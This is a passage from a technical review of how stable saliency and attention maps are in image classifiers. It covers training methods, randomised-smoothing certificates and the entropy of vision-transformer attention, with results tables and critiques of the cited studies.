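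Adversarial training had an unusually small budget here. For the ResNet-50 it was 0.0001 on standardised pixel values, whereas the attack on the maps had an ℓ2 radius of 1. Even if the training budget applied to each pixel value separately, the largest training perturbation would have an ℓ2 norm of only about 0.04. The comparison therefore shows little about adversarial training with the budgets people use to protect predictions. The small budget may also be why adversarial training didn't lower the accuracy.

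The networks were not especially accurate either. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch on the same dataset and reached 96.3% accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached a set threshold, to compare the networks at about the same training loss. That makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking might differ for fully trained networks.

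They repeated the attack on other networks and datasets, with these results for gradient maps:

| Dataset and network | No regularisation | Adversarial training | Gradient penalty | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| STL10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| STL10, small vision transformer | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
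| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Without regularisation, the maps of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, turned by only about 6 degrees, so there was little left to improve. The model's accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with the large learning rate and to 74% with the gradient penalty.

Adversarial training and the large learning rate lowered the average sensitivity in every network. The gradient penalty made the maps of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 less stable, and adversarial training worked best for that network. The results also depend on the attribution method. For integrated gradients on the Imagenette ResNet-50, sensitivity was 0.04 with adversarial training and 0.05 with the large learning rate, compared with 0.10 without regularisation. The best training method for one network and kind of map may not be the best for another.

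### Why a large learning rate might help

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights a short distance downhill on the loss, using a few examples at a time. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 a w^2$ for a single weight $w$. A step with learning rate η changes $w$ to $(1-\eta a)w$, which shrinks towards zero only if the curvature $a$ is below $2/\eta$. This limit is 400 when η = 0.005 but only 4 when η = 0.5, so training with a large learning rate can't settle in a sharply curved minimum.

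Mehrpanah and colleagues use a version of this limit for whole networks, which applies to the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix $G_\theta$, an approximation to the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\le\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

The next step connects the weights to the input. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $g$ is the gradient of a score with respect to that layer's output, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $gx^\top$, with length $\|g\|\|x\|$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top g$, which is at most $\|W\|\|g\|$ long. Therefore

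$$\|\nabla_x S\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W S\|.$$

If a network's scores change little when its weights change, they must also change little when the input changes, unless $W$ is large. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite theorems that extend this relationship to all the layers and combine the layer-dependent factors into a number $c$. In the same approximation, the largest input curvature is then at most $2/(c\eta)$ on average, so this limit falls as the learning rate $\eta$ rises.

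Besides a smooth loss and training that is close to convergence, the conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The learning rate is constant. The experiments used one that decayed slowly.
- $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this on a small three-layer network trained on handwritten digits.
- The squared-error loss, which they use for simplicity, behaves like the usual classification loss.

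Lowering the upper limit on curvature also does not guarantee that the curvature itself falls. With $c=1$ and a learning rate of η = 0.005, the limit is 400, but the curvature might be 2. With η = 0.5, the limit is 4 and the curvature might be 3. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the distance between limit and curvature shrinks as the learning rate rises. In this example it shrinks from 398 to 1, yet the curvature increases. A higher learning rate would lower the curvature if the curvature stayed close to its limit, and they cite evidence that the curvature in the weights does so as the learning rate increases. The theory makes the effect plausible, but experiments are needed to show that it occurs.

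The large learning rate also shortened the gradients, which for a normalised map offsets part of any fall in curvature.

Training diverges if the learning rate is too high, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that rates close to that limit can make the maps less stable again. Using a single large rate for all layers made the vision transformers unstable. The researchers traced this to the final classification layer, so they trained that layer at a tenth of the rate used for the rest of the network.

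### What adversarial training does to noise stability

Bhusal and colleagues used larger training budgets and tested how the maps respond to noise. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The budget per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for Imagenette.

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as the theory for ℓ∞ budgets predicts. It also made them more stable in what Bhusal and colleagues call the input-side sense. When Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the predicted class unchanged, the maps with and without noise had higher structural similarity for the adversarially trained networks on all three datasets. Sparsity may account for part of this gain, because the constants in the structural similarity index push it towards 1 where both maps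 are almost blank. Two sparse maps can therefore score well just by sharing large empty areas.

Their output-side measure compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores $z$. Among nearby inputs with the same predicted class, it takes the largest value of

$$\frac{\big\|\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big)/\Phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where the division by $\Phi(x)$ applies to each feature separately and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map changed a lot while the scores hardly moved. Adversarial training raised it in all six comparisons, such as from 11.03 to 13.12 for gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST.

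That increase may come from a smaller denominator, because adversarial training teaches the network to keep its scores steady. If the map's relative change falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the change in the scores falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 3 to 4 even though the map has become more stable. Sparse maps also contain many values near zero, and dividing by those can make tiny changes look large. The measure shows only whether the map changes more than the output does.

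To improve the output-side result, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map $A$ with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big).$$

Unlike β-smoothing, the block is part of the network during training and prediction, so the map describes the same network that classifies the image.

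| Gradient maps | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, output-side measure | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, output-side measure | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, output-side measure | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

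For gradient maps, smoothing recovered most of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues give no spreads for these figures, so a difference like 2.55 versus 2.54 may be due to chance. Smoothing also raised structural similarity under noise, most on Imagenette. The maps stayed about as sparse as before.

Other filters sometimes worked better. On Imagenette, a filter that replaces each value with the mean of its neighbours lowered the output-side measure for gradient maps to 2.52, below the value for ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, the same filter gave worse results for integrated gradients than adversarial training alone. The comparison doesn't include a network with the smoothing block and ordinary training, so it's unclear whether the block alone would stabilise maps without the loss of accuracy.

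On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, yet the network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, barely more than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Training also took much more computation, since each update on CIFAR-10 followed a 40-step attack.

In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from the three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5, using images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. But the adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on both datasets. Clean maps made people trust the less accurate classifiers more, so high user ratings are poor evidence that a map is trustworthy.

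Bhusal and colleagues also tested only random noise. Whether the smoothing block protects against an explanation attack is still an open question.

### Choosing a method for an existing model

The learning rate is a good place to start when training a network from scratch, because adjusting it requires little beyond the training runs needed to tune it. A developer can train at several rates, such as 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and record the accuracy and map stability at each. On Imagenette the large rate improved both, so ordinary tuning for accuracy might have selected it anyway, and a network that already uses a well-chosen rate may have little more to gain.

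Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy, so it makes sense mainly when the predictions need protection too. A gradient penalty is worth trying if training can take four times as long. R2ET suits models whose users read a short list of important features.

There is much less evidence for pretrained models. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained every network from scratch and leave pretrained transformers and larger datasets such as ImageNet to future work. Their argument about the learning rate concerns the end of a full training run, and they warn that it may fail for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. A very large learning rate during fine-tuning could also destroy what the model has already learned. Fine-tuning with a gradient penalty seems less risky. If it takes a tenth as many updates as the original training and each update takes four times as long,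 it adds 40% to the original training time. Fine-tuning alone may change the stability of the maps, so the developer should compare the result with a model fine-tuned for the same number of updates without the penalty.

A network may be too large to retrain. Four times the computation is tolerable for a network that trains overnight, but not for one that took months on a large cluster. For such large networks, SmoothGrad or an average of several attribution methods is more practical, provided that someone attacks the resulting map directly before relying on it.

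Replacing a model already in use with a retrained version affects every prediction as well as the maps. A hospital would have to validate the new classifier before using it on patients. The new network's stable maps also would not explain decisions the old one made. To review those decisions, the hospital has to keep the old network and report how much its maps change under noise and attack.

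## Proving that a map cannot change much

Even a good attack can miss a stronger perturbation, so it gives only an upper bound on the worst-case overlap between the top features of two maps. If an attack finds a perturbation that cuts the overlap to 60%, the worst-case overlap is 60% or less. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can cut the overlap below, say, 40%. The worst case then lies between 40% and 60%.

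Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, consider the exact worst case infeasible to compute for most modern classifiers, so they compute a lower bound on the overlap instead. A bound based on the network's weights, like the curvature bound of Dombrowski and colleagues, is probably far too loose for a deep network. Levine and colleagues therefore use randomised smoothing, which doesn't require access to the weights and which other researchers had developed to certify class predictions.

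### From noisy copies to a guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that either occurs or doesn't, such as "this pixel ranks in the top half of the map".
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and count how often the outcome occurs.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit $p$ on the true probability of the outcome, at a chosen confidence level.
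4. Convert $p$ into a radius, $R=\sigma\,z(p)$.

Here $z(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. It is 0 for $p=0.5$, 0.674 for $p=0.75$ and 2.33 for $p=0.99$. With σ = 0.15, an outcome with a probability of at least 0.75 gets a radius of 0.10, and one with a probability of at least 0.99 gets 0.35. For any point within that ℓ2 distance of the input, the outcome still occurs in more than half of all possible noisy copies of that point.

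The last step works because moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of any outcome can change only a little. It falls fastest if the outcome occurs on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. That case is simple enough to calculate exactly, and it gives a limit for every other case:

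$$z\big(p(x+\delta)\big)\;\ge\;z\big(p(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

The right-hand side stays above zero, and the probability above one half, as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,z(p)$. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also lists derivations based on differential privacy and Rényi divergence, but says this worst-case approach performs best.

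The confidence level in step 3 concerns the random draw of noise. At 99.9% confidence, there is at most a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample produced too high a limit. It doesn't mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds, because if the limit is correct, no perturbation within the radius can overturn the majority.

### Certifying the overlap of the top features

Levine and colleagues extend the argument from yes-or-no outcomes to averages of scores between 0 and 1. For each of many noisy copies of the input, they take the absolute values of the gradient and scale them so that the largest is 1. They then average the resulting maps, as SmoothGrad does with unscaled gradients. A perturbation of length ρ can raise or lower any feature's average by at most ρ/σ on the $z$ scale, so a feature that leads another by at least 2ρ/σ on that scale stays ahead of it.

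If $\bar h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest average, at least $i$ of the top $k$ features stay in the top $k$ whenever

$$z\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big)-z\big(\bar h_{[2k-i]}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

The rank $2k-i$ comes from a counting argument. Suppose $k=10$ and $i=8$, so the condition compares the 8th and 12th features. If fewer than eight of the old top ten remained, the new top ten would contain at least three new features. Only one of them could have ranked 11th, so at least two would have ranked 12th or lower. But the old top eight still score higher than every feature from the 12th down, so they would all be in the new top ten too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than eight remained.

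Averages over a finite number of copies also need a margin of error. With $d$ input numbers, $n$ copies and a failure probability of $q$, the margin is

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/q)}{2n}}.$$

For a 224 × 224 colour image and $q=0.05$, 50 copies give a margin of 0.395. The calculation lowers one average and raises the other by this amount, so a proof for even a tiny perturbation would require a gap of 0.79 between the averages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031.

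The guarantees for scaled gradients were still too weak to be useful. One likely reason is that a few extreme values in each map set the scale and push the other scores towards zero, leaving small gaps between the averages. Levine and colleagues set the scores in each noisy map to 1 for a chosen top share of the features and to 0 for the rest. Each average in this "Sparsified SmoothGrad" map is the share of noisy copies in which the feature ranked in the top group. This version gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $k$ equal to 20% of the features.

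They also ran an attack on CIFAR-10. The sparsified map has no gradient to follow, so they attacked a slightly modified version of it. Under attack, this version kept more of its top features than SmoothGrad did, but only about as many as an average of squared gradients, for which the certificate had been useless. A map without a useful certificate may therefore be just as stable in practice as one with a certificate. The attack used a separately trained softplus network to find the perturbations, so it was not the strongest possible.

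*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a robust prediction does not guarantee a stable map. Levine and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits to resist prediction attacks, then attacked its maps. On average, 58.5% of the top features remained among the top features, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network and 25% expected by chance. However, adversarial training stabilised maps in some experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, so its effect has to be measured for each network.

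### Certifying individual pixels

The overlap certificate gives one number for the whole map and doesn't tell a viewer which highlighted pixels to trust. The same is true of *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, which limits the largest dissimilarity between two maps. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, also object that a few unstable pixels can have a disproportionate effect on such a number. They certify each pixel separately:

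1. Add Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the image and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Count how often each pixel falls into each group.
4. If the count shows with enough confidence that one group has a probability above a threshold τ, certify the pixel as belonging to that group. Otherwise, abstain.

The default settings are σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and a confidence level of 99.9%, which give every certified pixel the same radius of 0.10. The method needs only the finished maps, so it works with any attribution method.

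For a single pixel, 89 of the 100 copies must agree, far more than a simple majority, before one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true probability is above 0.75. If the 0.1% risk of error has to cover all 50,176 pixels together, dividing it equally among them raises the requirement to 96.

With τ = 0.95, none of the methods had any certified pixels because 100 copies were too few. An outcome with a probability of exactly 0.95 occurs in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, which exceeds the permitted 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify a pixel. Unanimous votes would be enough with 135 copies for a single pixel and 346 for the whole map.

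Anani and colleagues state that a certified pixel keeps its certified class everywhere within the radius, but their proof supports a slightly weaker claim. If a pixel ranks as important with probability 0.76, a perturbation within the radius can reduce that probability to just over 0.5. Most noisy copies would still mark the pixel as important, but the method would abstain because the probability is below the threshold of 0.75. An attacker within the radius can therefore remove certified pixels from the certified map, but cannot turn an important pixel into an unimportant one.

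### Twelve attribution methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues tested twelve methods on 100 ImageNet images that two of their networks had classified with high confidence. The networks were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The methods fall into three families:

- **Backpropagation:** gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation.
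- **Activation maps:** Grad-CAM and four relatives (CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM), which weight the activations inside the network.
- **Perturbation:** occlusion, and RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the network's output when that pixel is visible.

They computed each map both at the input and at the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged that layer's coarse grid to the size of the image. CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation were not available for the transformer.

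Besides the share of certified pixels, they measured localisation and faithfulness. For localisation, they put four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and calculated the share of pixels certified as important that lay in the image of the class being explained. A random map would score 25%. For faithfulness, they deleted the pixels certified as important, starting with the top 10%, and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. The paper presents the results as charts without exact values, so the table describes the ResNet-18 results in words.

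| Map | Share of pixels certified | Localisation | Fall in probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, input | Highest at this layer | Nearly perfect for the top 10% | Among the steepest |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, input | Second highest | Nearly perfect for the top 10% | Among the steepest |
| Grad-CAM, input | Low | Near or below random | Smallest |
| Gradient and guided backpropagation, last layer | Among the highest | About random | Steep |

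At the input, the share for the other backpropagation methods was close to zero when half of the pixels counted as important, because pixels kept moving between the important and unimportant halves. Most methods did better at the last layer. Anani and colleagues found that RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best balance across all five networks. On the transformer, RISE remained highly robust, while activation maps did much worse than on the convolutional networks.

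The last row of the table shows that a map can have a high share of certified pixels and still explain nothing. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation produce nearly the same grid pattern for every image, which makes the pattern easy to certify. Deleting the pixels in this pattern still lowered the class probability, but Anani and colleagues suspect that was because the holes disrupted the prediction.

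The size of the top group also affects the scores. If only 10% of pixels count as important, a method that returns random scores puts each pixel in the unimportant group 90% of the time. This exceeds the 75% threshold, so with enough noisy copies the certificate would cover the entire random map. At 50%, the certificate would cover none of the map. The total share of certified pixels is therefore informative at 50%, but at 10% only the pixels certified as important are informative.

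Localisation scores can favour methods that certify few pixels. The correct image fills a quarter of the grid, so a method that certifies the whole top half can score at most 50%, while a method that abstains on almost everything can score 100% by certifying a few pixels in the correct image. This may help explain why the gradient had the best localisation of the backpropagation methods at the input, despite certifying hardly any pixels. The deletion test, by contrast, favours methods that certify more pixels, because it removes more of the image for them. Deleting the same number of pixels for every method would be fairer.

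RISE may also owe part of its robustness to low resolution. Anani and colleagues credit its random masks, but they generate those masks on a 6 × 6 grid, so each cell covers about 37 × 37 pixels. By comparison, their occlusion window at the input is 16 pixels wide. RISE is also slow to certify. With 6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies, it takes 600,000 forward passes per image, whereas the gradient takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

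### How small the certified radius is

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked maps by changing each pixel value in an image by up to 8/255. In a 224 × 224 colour image, these changes can have a combined ℓ2 length of about 12.2, about 120 times Anani and colleagues' radius of 0.10. This comparison assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, but Anani and colleagues do not specify the scale. If they added the noise after standardising the pixels, a common step that divides values by a standard deviation of about 0.23, the radius would be about 0.023 on the scale from 0 to 1.

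Even on the more favourable assumption, a radius of 0.10 covers only very small changes to the image. It allows a change of 25 brightness levels out of 255 in a single colour value, or of one level in about 650 of the 150,528 values. Saving a photograph in a lossy format can easily change more than that. For the radius of 0.03 that Levine and colleagues used, the limit is one level in about 58 values.

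More noise gives a larger radius but makes the maps less stable. When Anani and colleagues raised σ from 0.15 to 0.25 and 0.33, the radius grew to 0.17 and 0.22, but the share of certified pixels fell for most methods. To reach a radius of 12.2 with a threshold of 0.75, σ would have to be 18 times the full range of pixel values, which would leave nothing of the image. Even a threshold of 0.999 would require a σ of almost four times the range. These certificates therefore cannot rule out the published attacks at ε = 8, but they do rule out very small perturbations, including untested ones.

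### Whether the prediction survives when more features are revealed

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for a different property. They select features from a map, such as the top 25%, and blank out the rest of the input. The explanation is stable if revealing some of the hidden features doesn't change the network's prediction. In one of their examples, LIME selected parts of a photograph from which a vision transformer still recognised a loggerhead sea turtle. When they revealed three more patches, the prediction changed to "coral reef".

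An explanation is "hard stable" at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. Soft stability asks instead what share of these additions leave it unchanged. Jin and colleagues estimate that share, the stability rate, by sampling:

1. Choose how many features to add, from 0 to $r$, giving each number a probability in proportion to how many different additions of that size exist.
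2. Choose that many hidden features at random and reveal them.
3. Check whether the prediction is the same as for the original selection.
4. Repeat $N$ times and calculate the share of samples in which it was.

The estimate is within $t$ of the true rate, with a failure probability of at most $q$, if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2t^2}.$$

For $t=0.1$ and $q=0.1$, this requires 150 samples. An error of $t=0.01$ would require about 15,000. The number of samples doesn't depend on the network or on how many features the input has. The method tests the original classifier, without smoothing.

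The sampling favors sizes with more possible combinations of patches. Jin and colleagues divide an image into 196 patches, so selecting 25% leaves 147 hidden. At $r=10$, about 93% of samples add exactly ten patches. At $r=100$, a typical sample adds about 74, or half of the hidden patches, where the number of combinations peaks. A stability rate "up to 100" therefore mostly describes the effect of adding about 74 patches.

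If the prediction stays the same in every sample, fewer samples are enough for a related guarantee. For example, 22 successes out of 22 give 90% confidence that at most 10% of the additions change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, although hard stability requires that no addition change the prediction. There are about $10^{15}$ ways to add ten patches out of 147, so up to 10% of them, or around 100 trillion, could change it. The method is a random test with a known margin of error, and an adversary who picks the patches can still find one of the exceptions.

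MuS, an earlier method by Xue and colleagues, certifies hard stability. It averages the classifier's predictions over inputs in which it keeps each feature with probability λ, and its guarantees extend no further than a radius of $1/(2\lambda)$. At λ = 0.25, that is two features, and smoothing this heavy noticeably reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues report much larger radii for their own method, but their sampling only bounds how common harmful additions are, whereas MuS rules out every harmful addition within its radius.

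The experiments ran a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 short texts. On images, LIME and SHAP explanations had the highest stability rates, ahead of integrated gradients and MFABA, another gradient-based method. All four did better than a random selection. On text, the methods' stability rates were hard to distinguish.

Milder smoothing, which keeps each feature with a probability λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, most clearly for the ResNets. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing raises a lower limit on the rate by multiplying its distance from 1 by λ, so at λ = 0.5 a limit of 0.6 becomes 0.8. The actual rate need not rise by as much.

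Soft stability doesn't measure whether the map changes when the input does. For the classifier that tests whether $\max(x_1,x_2)$ exceeds 0.5, the gradient map selects $x_1$ at (1.00, 0.99) and $x_2$ at (0.99, 1.00). Revealing the other number leaves the class unchanged, so the stability rate is 100% at both inputs even though the explanation has changed completely.

The definition also compares each prediction with the one for the selected features, not the one for the full input. If the network mistakes the selected parts of a turtle for a coral reef and keeps doing so as more patches appear, the explanation counts as stable. A tester should therefore first check that the selected features alone give the original label.

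### Comparing the certificates

The costs in the table are for one explanation. They use the settings above, including $t=q=0.1$ for Jin and colleagues.

| Certificate | What it guarantees | Object | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, top-k overlap | At least $i$ of the top $k$ features stay in the top $k$ for every ℓ2 perturbation up to ρ | Averaged gradient map with scores replaced by 0 or 1 | 95% | 8,192 gradient maps |
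| Anani and colleagues, pixel by pixel | A certified pixel stays in the same group in most noisy copies, for every ℓ2 perturbation below 0.10 | Vote over noisy copies, for any attribution method | 99.9% | 100 maps |
| Jin and colleagues, soft stability | The estimated share of additions that keep the prediction is within 0.1 of the true share | Prediction of the original network from selected features | 90% | About 150 predictions |
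| Jin and colleagues, "hard" version | At most 10% of additions change the prediction | The same | 90% | 22 predictions, all of which must agree |

Only the first two certificates cover a worst case, and both apply to a smoothed map. If someone certifies the smoothed map but displays the ordinary gradient map, the guarantee does not cover the displayed map.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* also smooths the map, but uses conformal prediction to obtain a limit on how fast the map changes. Conformal prediction uses earlier examples to set a limit that a new example will exceed only with a chosen probability. This normally requires the new example to come from the same source as the earlier ones, and an attacker can supply one that doesn't. According to the paper, the certificate gets weaker under stress.

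None of these certificates proves that a map is faithful, and even a map that never changed would pass both worst-case ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies a different kind of explanation, the parts of a network that carry out a task, and warns that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model.

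## Attention maps and vision-language models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, split their input into tokens. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, each block of 16 × 16 pixels becomes a token, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 tokens, plus a class token that the network uses to make its prediction. Gradient maps work on these networks too, but many people instead use the attention weights, which the network has already computed.

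### Reading a map from attention weights

In every layer, each token $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer compares the token's query with all the keys and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt m)}{\sum_h\exp(q_i^\top k_h/\sqrt m)},$$

where $m$ is the length of the key vectors. It then mixes the values in these proportions, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The weights that the class token gives to the patches form a heatmap of 14 × 14 cells.

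The simplest attention map uses the weights from the last layer. But by that layer, each patch's token contains information from the rest of the image, so a high weight on the token does not necessarily mean that the patch itself mattered. Another option is to average the weights over all layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tracks how information mixes across layers. It averages each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, to represent the skip connection, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. Their attention flow method treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each patch to the output.

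### Why curvature no longer governs stability

The Hessian of the score determines how a gradient map changes under a small perturbation of the input. The network computes attention weights before it computes the score, so their change depends on their own first derivatives rather than on that Hessian.

Suppose a layer gives two patches the same value vector $v$, and a change to the image affects only their keys. The layer's output is $a_1v+a_2v=v$ for any attention weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, since they sum to 1. The attention map can therefore move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while the score stays constant, with no curvature in that direction.

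This also makes an attack simpler, because the attacker needs only first derivatives of the attention weights. These don't vanish in a ReLU network, so the attacker doesn't need a copy of the network that uses softplus instead.

### The entropy limit

Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the stability of softmax attention to its entropy, $-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$, which is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. They assume that a layer's entropy cannot fall below some minimum, and conclude that the weights can change less when that minimum is higher. Their proof is that every attention map allowed by a high minimum is also allowed by a lower one, so raising the minimum can't increase the largest distance between two allowed maps.

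With three tokens, one can calculate that distance. The table is an illustration, using the ℓ2 distance between the weights.

| Minimum entropy | Two allowed maps that are furthest apart | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1.41 |
| 0.67 | (0.76, 0.19, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.19, 0.76) | 1.01 |
| 0.96 | (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) | 0.61 |
| 1.10 (= ln 3) | Only (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is allowed | 0 |

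A high minimum therefore guarantees stability only by keeping the map close to uniform, so that it highlights nothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues reject raising the softmax temperature, which divides all the query–key scores by a constant, because it has this effect.

A low minimum entropy allows large changes in the attention map but doesn't cause them. The proof doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it covers any two maps the layer could produce, however different their inputs. For example, query–key scores of (10, 0, 0) for three tokens put almost all the weight on the first, and changing the scores to (9, 1, 0) barely moves the weights. The same change applied to scores of (0, 0, 0) gives (−1, 1, 0) and moves the weights by 0.42, although that map started at the highest possible entropy. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that reducing curvature cannot, in general, improve stability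 beyond the entropy limit. But an upper limit on the change doesn't prevent a training method from making the actual change much smaller.

A large learning rate tends to enlarge the query and key weights. Attention scores of (0.1, 0, 0) give attention weights of about (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), so moving the 0.1 to the second token has little effect. If the scores were 50 times larger, the attention weights would be about (0.99, 0.01, 0.01), and the same swap would move nearly all the weight. In ViT-B/16 networks trained on Imagenette at a learning rate of 0.001, the average attention entropy was about 5.3 in every layer, close to the maximum. At a learning rate of 0.45, it was between 4.0 and 4.9.

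### Which training methods carried over

Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked the attention maps of networks trained with the same methods they had compared for gradient maps. They also replaced softmax attention with "kernelised" attention, which applies a function such as GELU to the queries and keys, then multiplies them without forcing the weights to sum to one. The table gives average sensitivities on Imagenette, where 0 means the map did not change direction.

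| Attention and training | Last layer | Average of layers | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no regularisation | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, gradient penalty | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Softmax, large learning rate | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Kernelised, no regularisation | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
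| Kernelised, gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Kernelised, large learning rate | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kernelised, adversarial training | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The gradient penalty and the large learning rate, which had stabilised gradient maps on this dataset, did not stabilise attention maps. With softmax, the large learning rate increased the average turn of the rollout map from about 7 to 20 degrees. Adversarial training still helped, but only slightly. Smoother activation functions and sharpness-aware minimisation made little difference.

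Without softmax, the large learning rate improved the last-layer, rollout and flow maps. But removing softmax had made the last-layer and rollout maps much less stable, and the large learning rate only partly made up for it. The last-layer map still had a sensitivity of 0.33, against 0.14 for ordinary softmax attention. The map that combines attention with gradients became more sensitive, going from 0.73 to 1.01. Someone who wants stable attention maps therefore has little reason to replace softmax, and doing so also rules out reusing pretrained weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the replacement as a test of their explanation, not a finished defence.

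This test gives mixed support. The large learning rate helped only with GELU, not with ReLU, softplus or two other functions, so removing the normalisation is not enough. Mehrpanah and colleagues can't yet explain why such similar functions behave so differently.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the entropy account poorly. For the softmax networks, the average entropy was within 0.0001 of its maximum under every training method, yet the sensitivity of the last-layer map ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The two networks with the lowest entropy were among those with a sensitivity of 0.00. The entropies are averages over layers, while the theorem concerns each layer's minimum, and a sensitivity of 0.00 could also mean that the attack failed. Still, measuring average entropy can't replace attacking the map.

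The low sensitivities on Imagenette also need careful interpretation. The unregularised softmax network had an average entropy of 5.26, close to the maximum of 5.28 for 196 patches. At that entropy, the weights typically differ from their mean by only about 20%. As vectors, two such maps point in nearly the same direction even if they rank the patches differently, so a tester should subtract each map's mean before comparing them, as Pearson correlation does.

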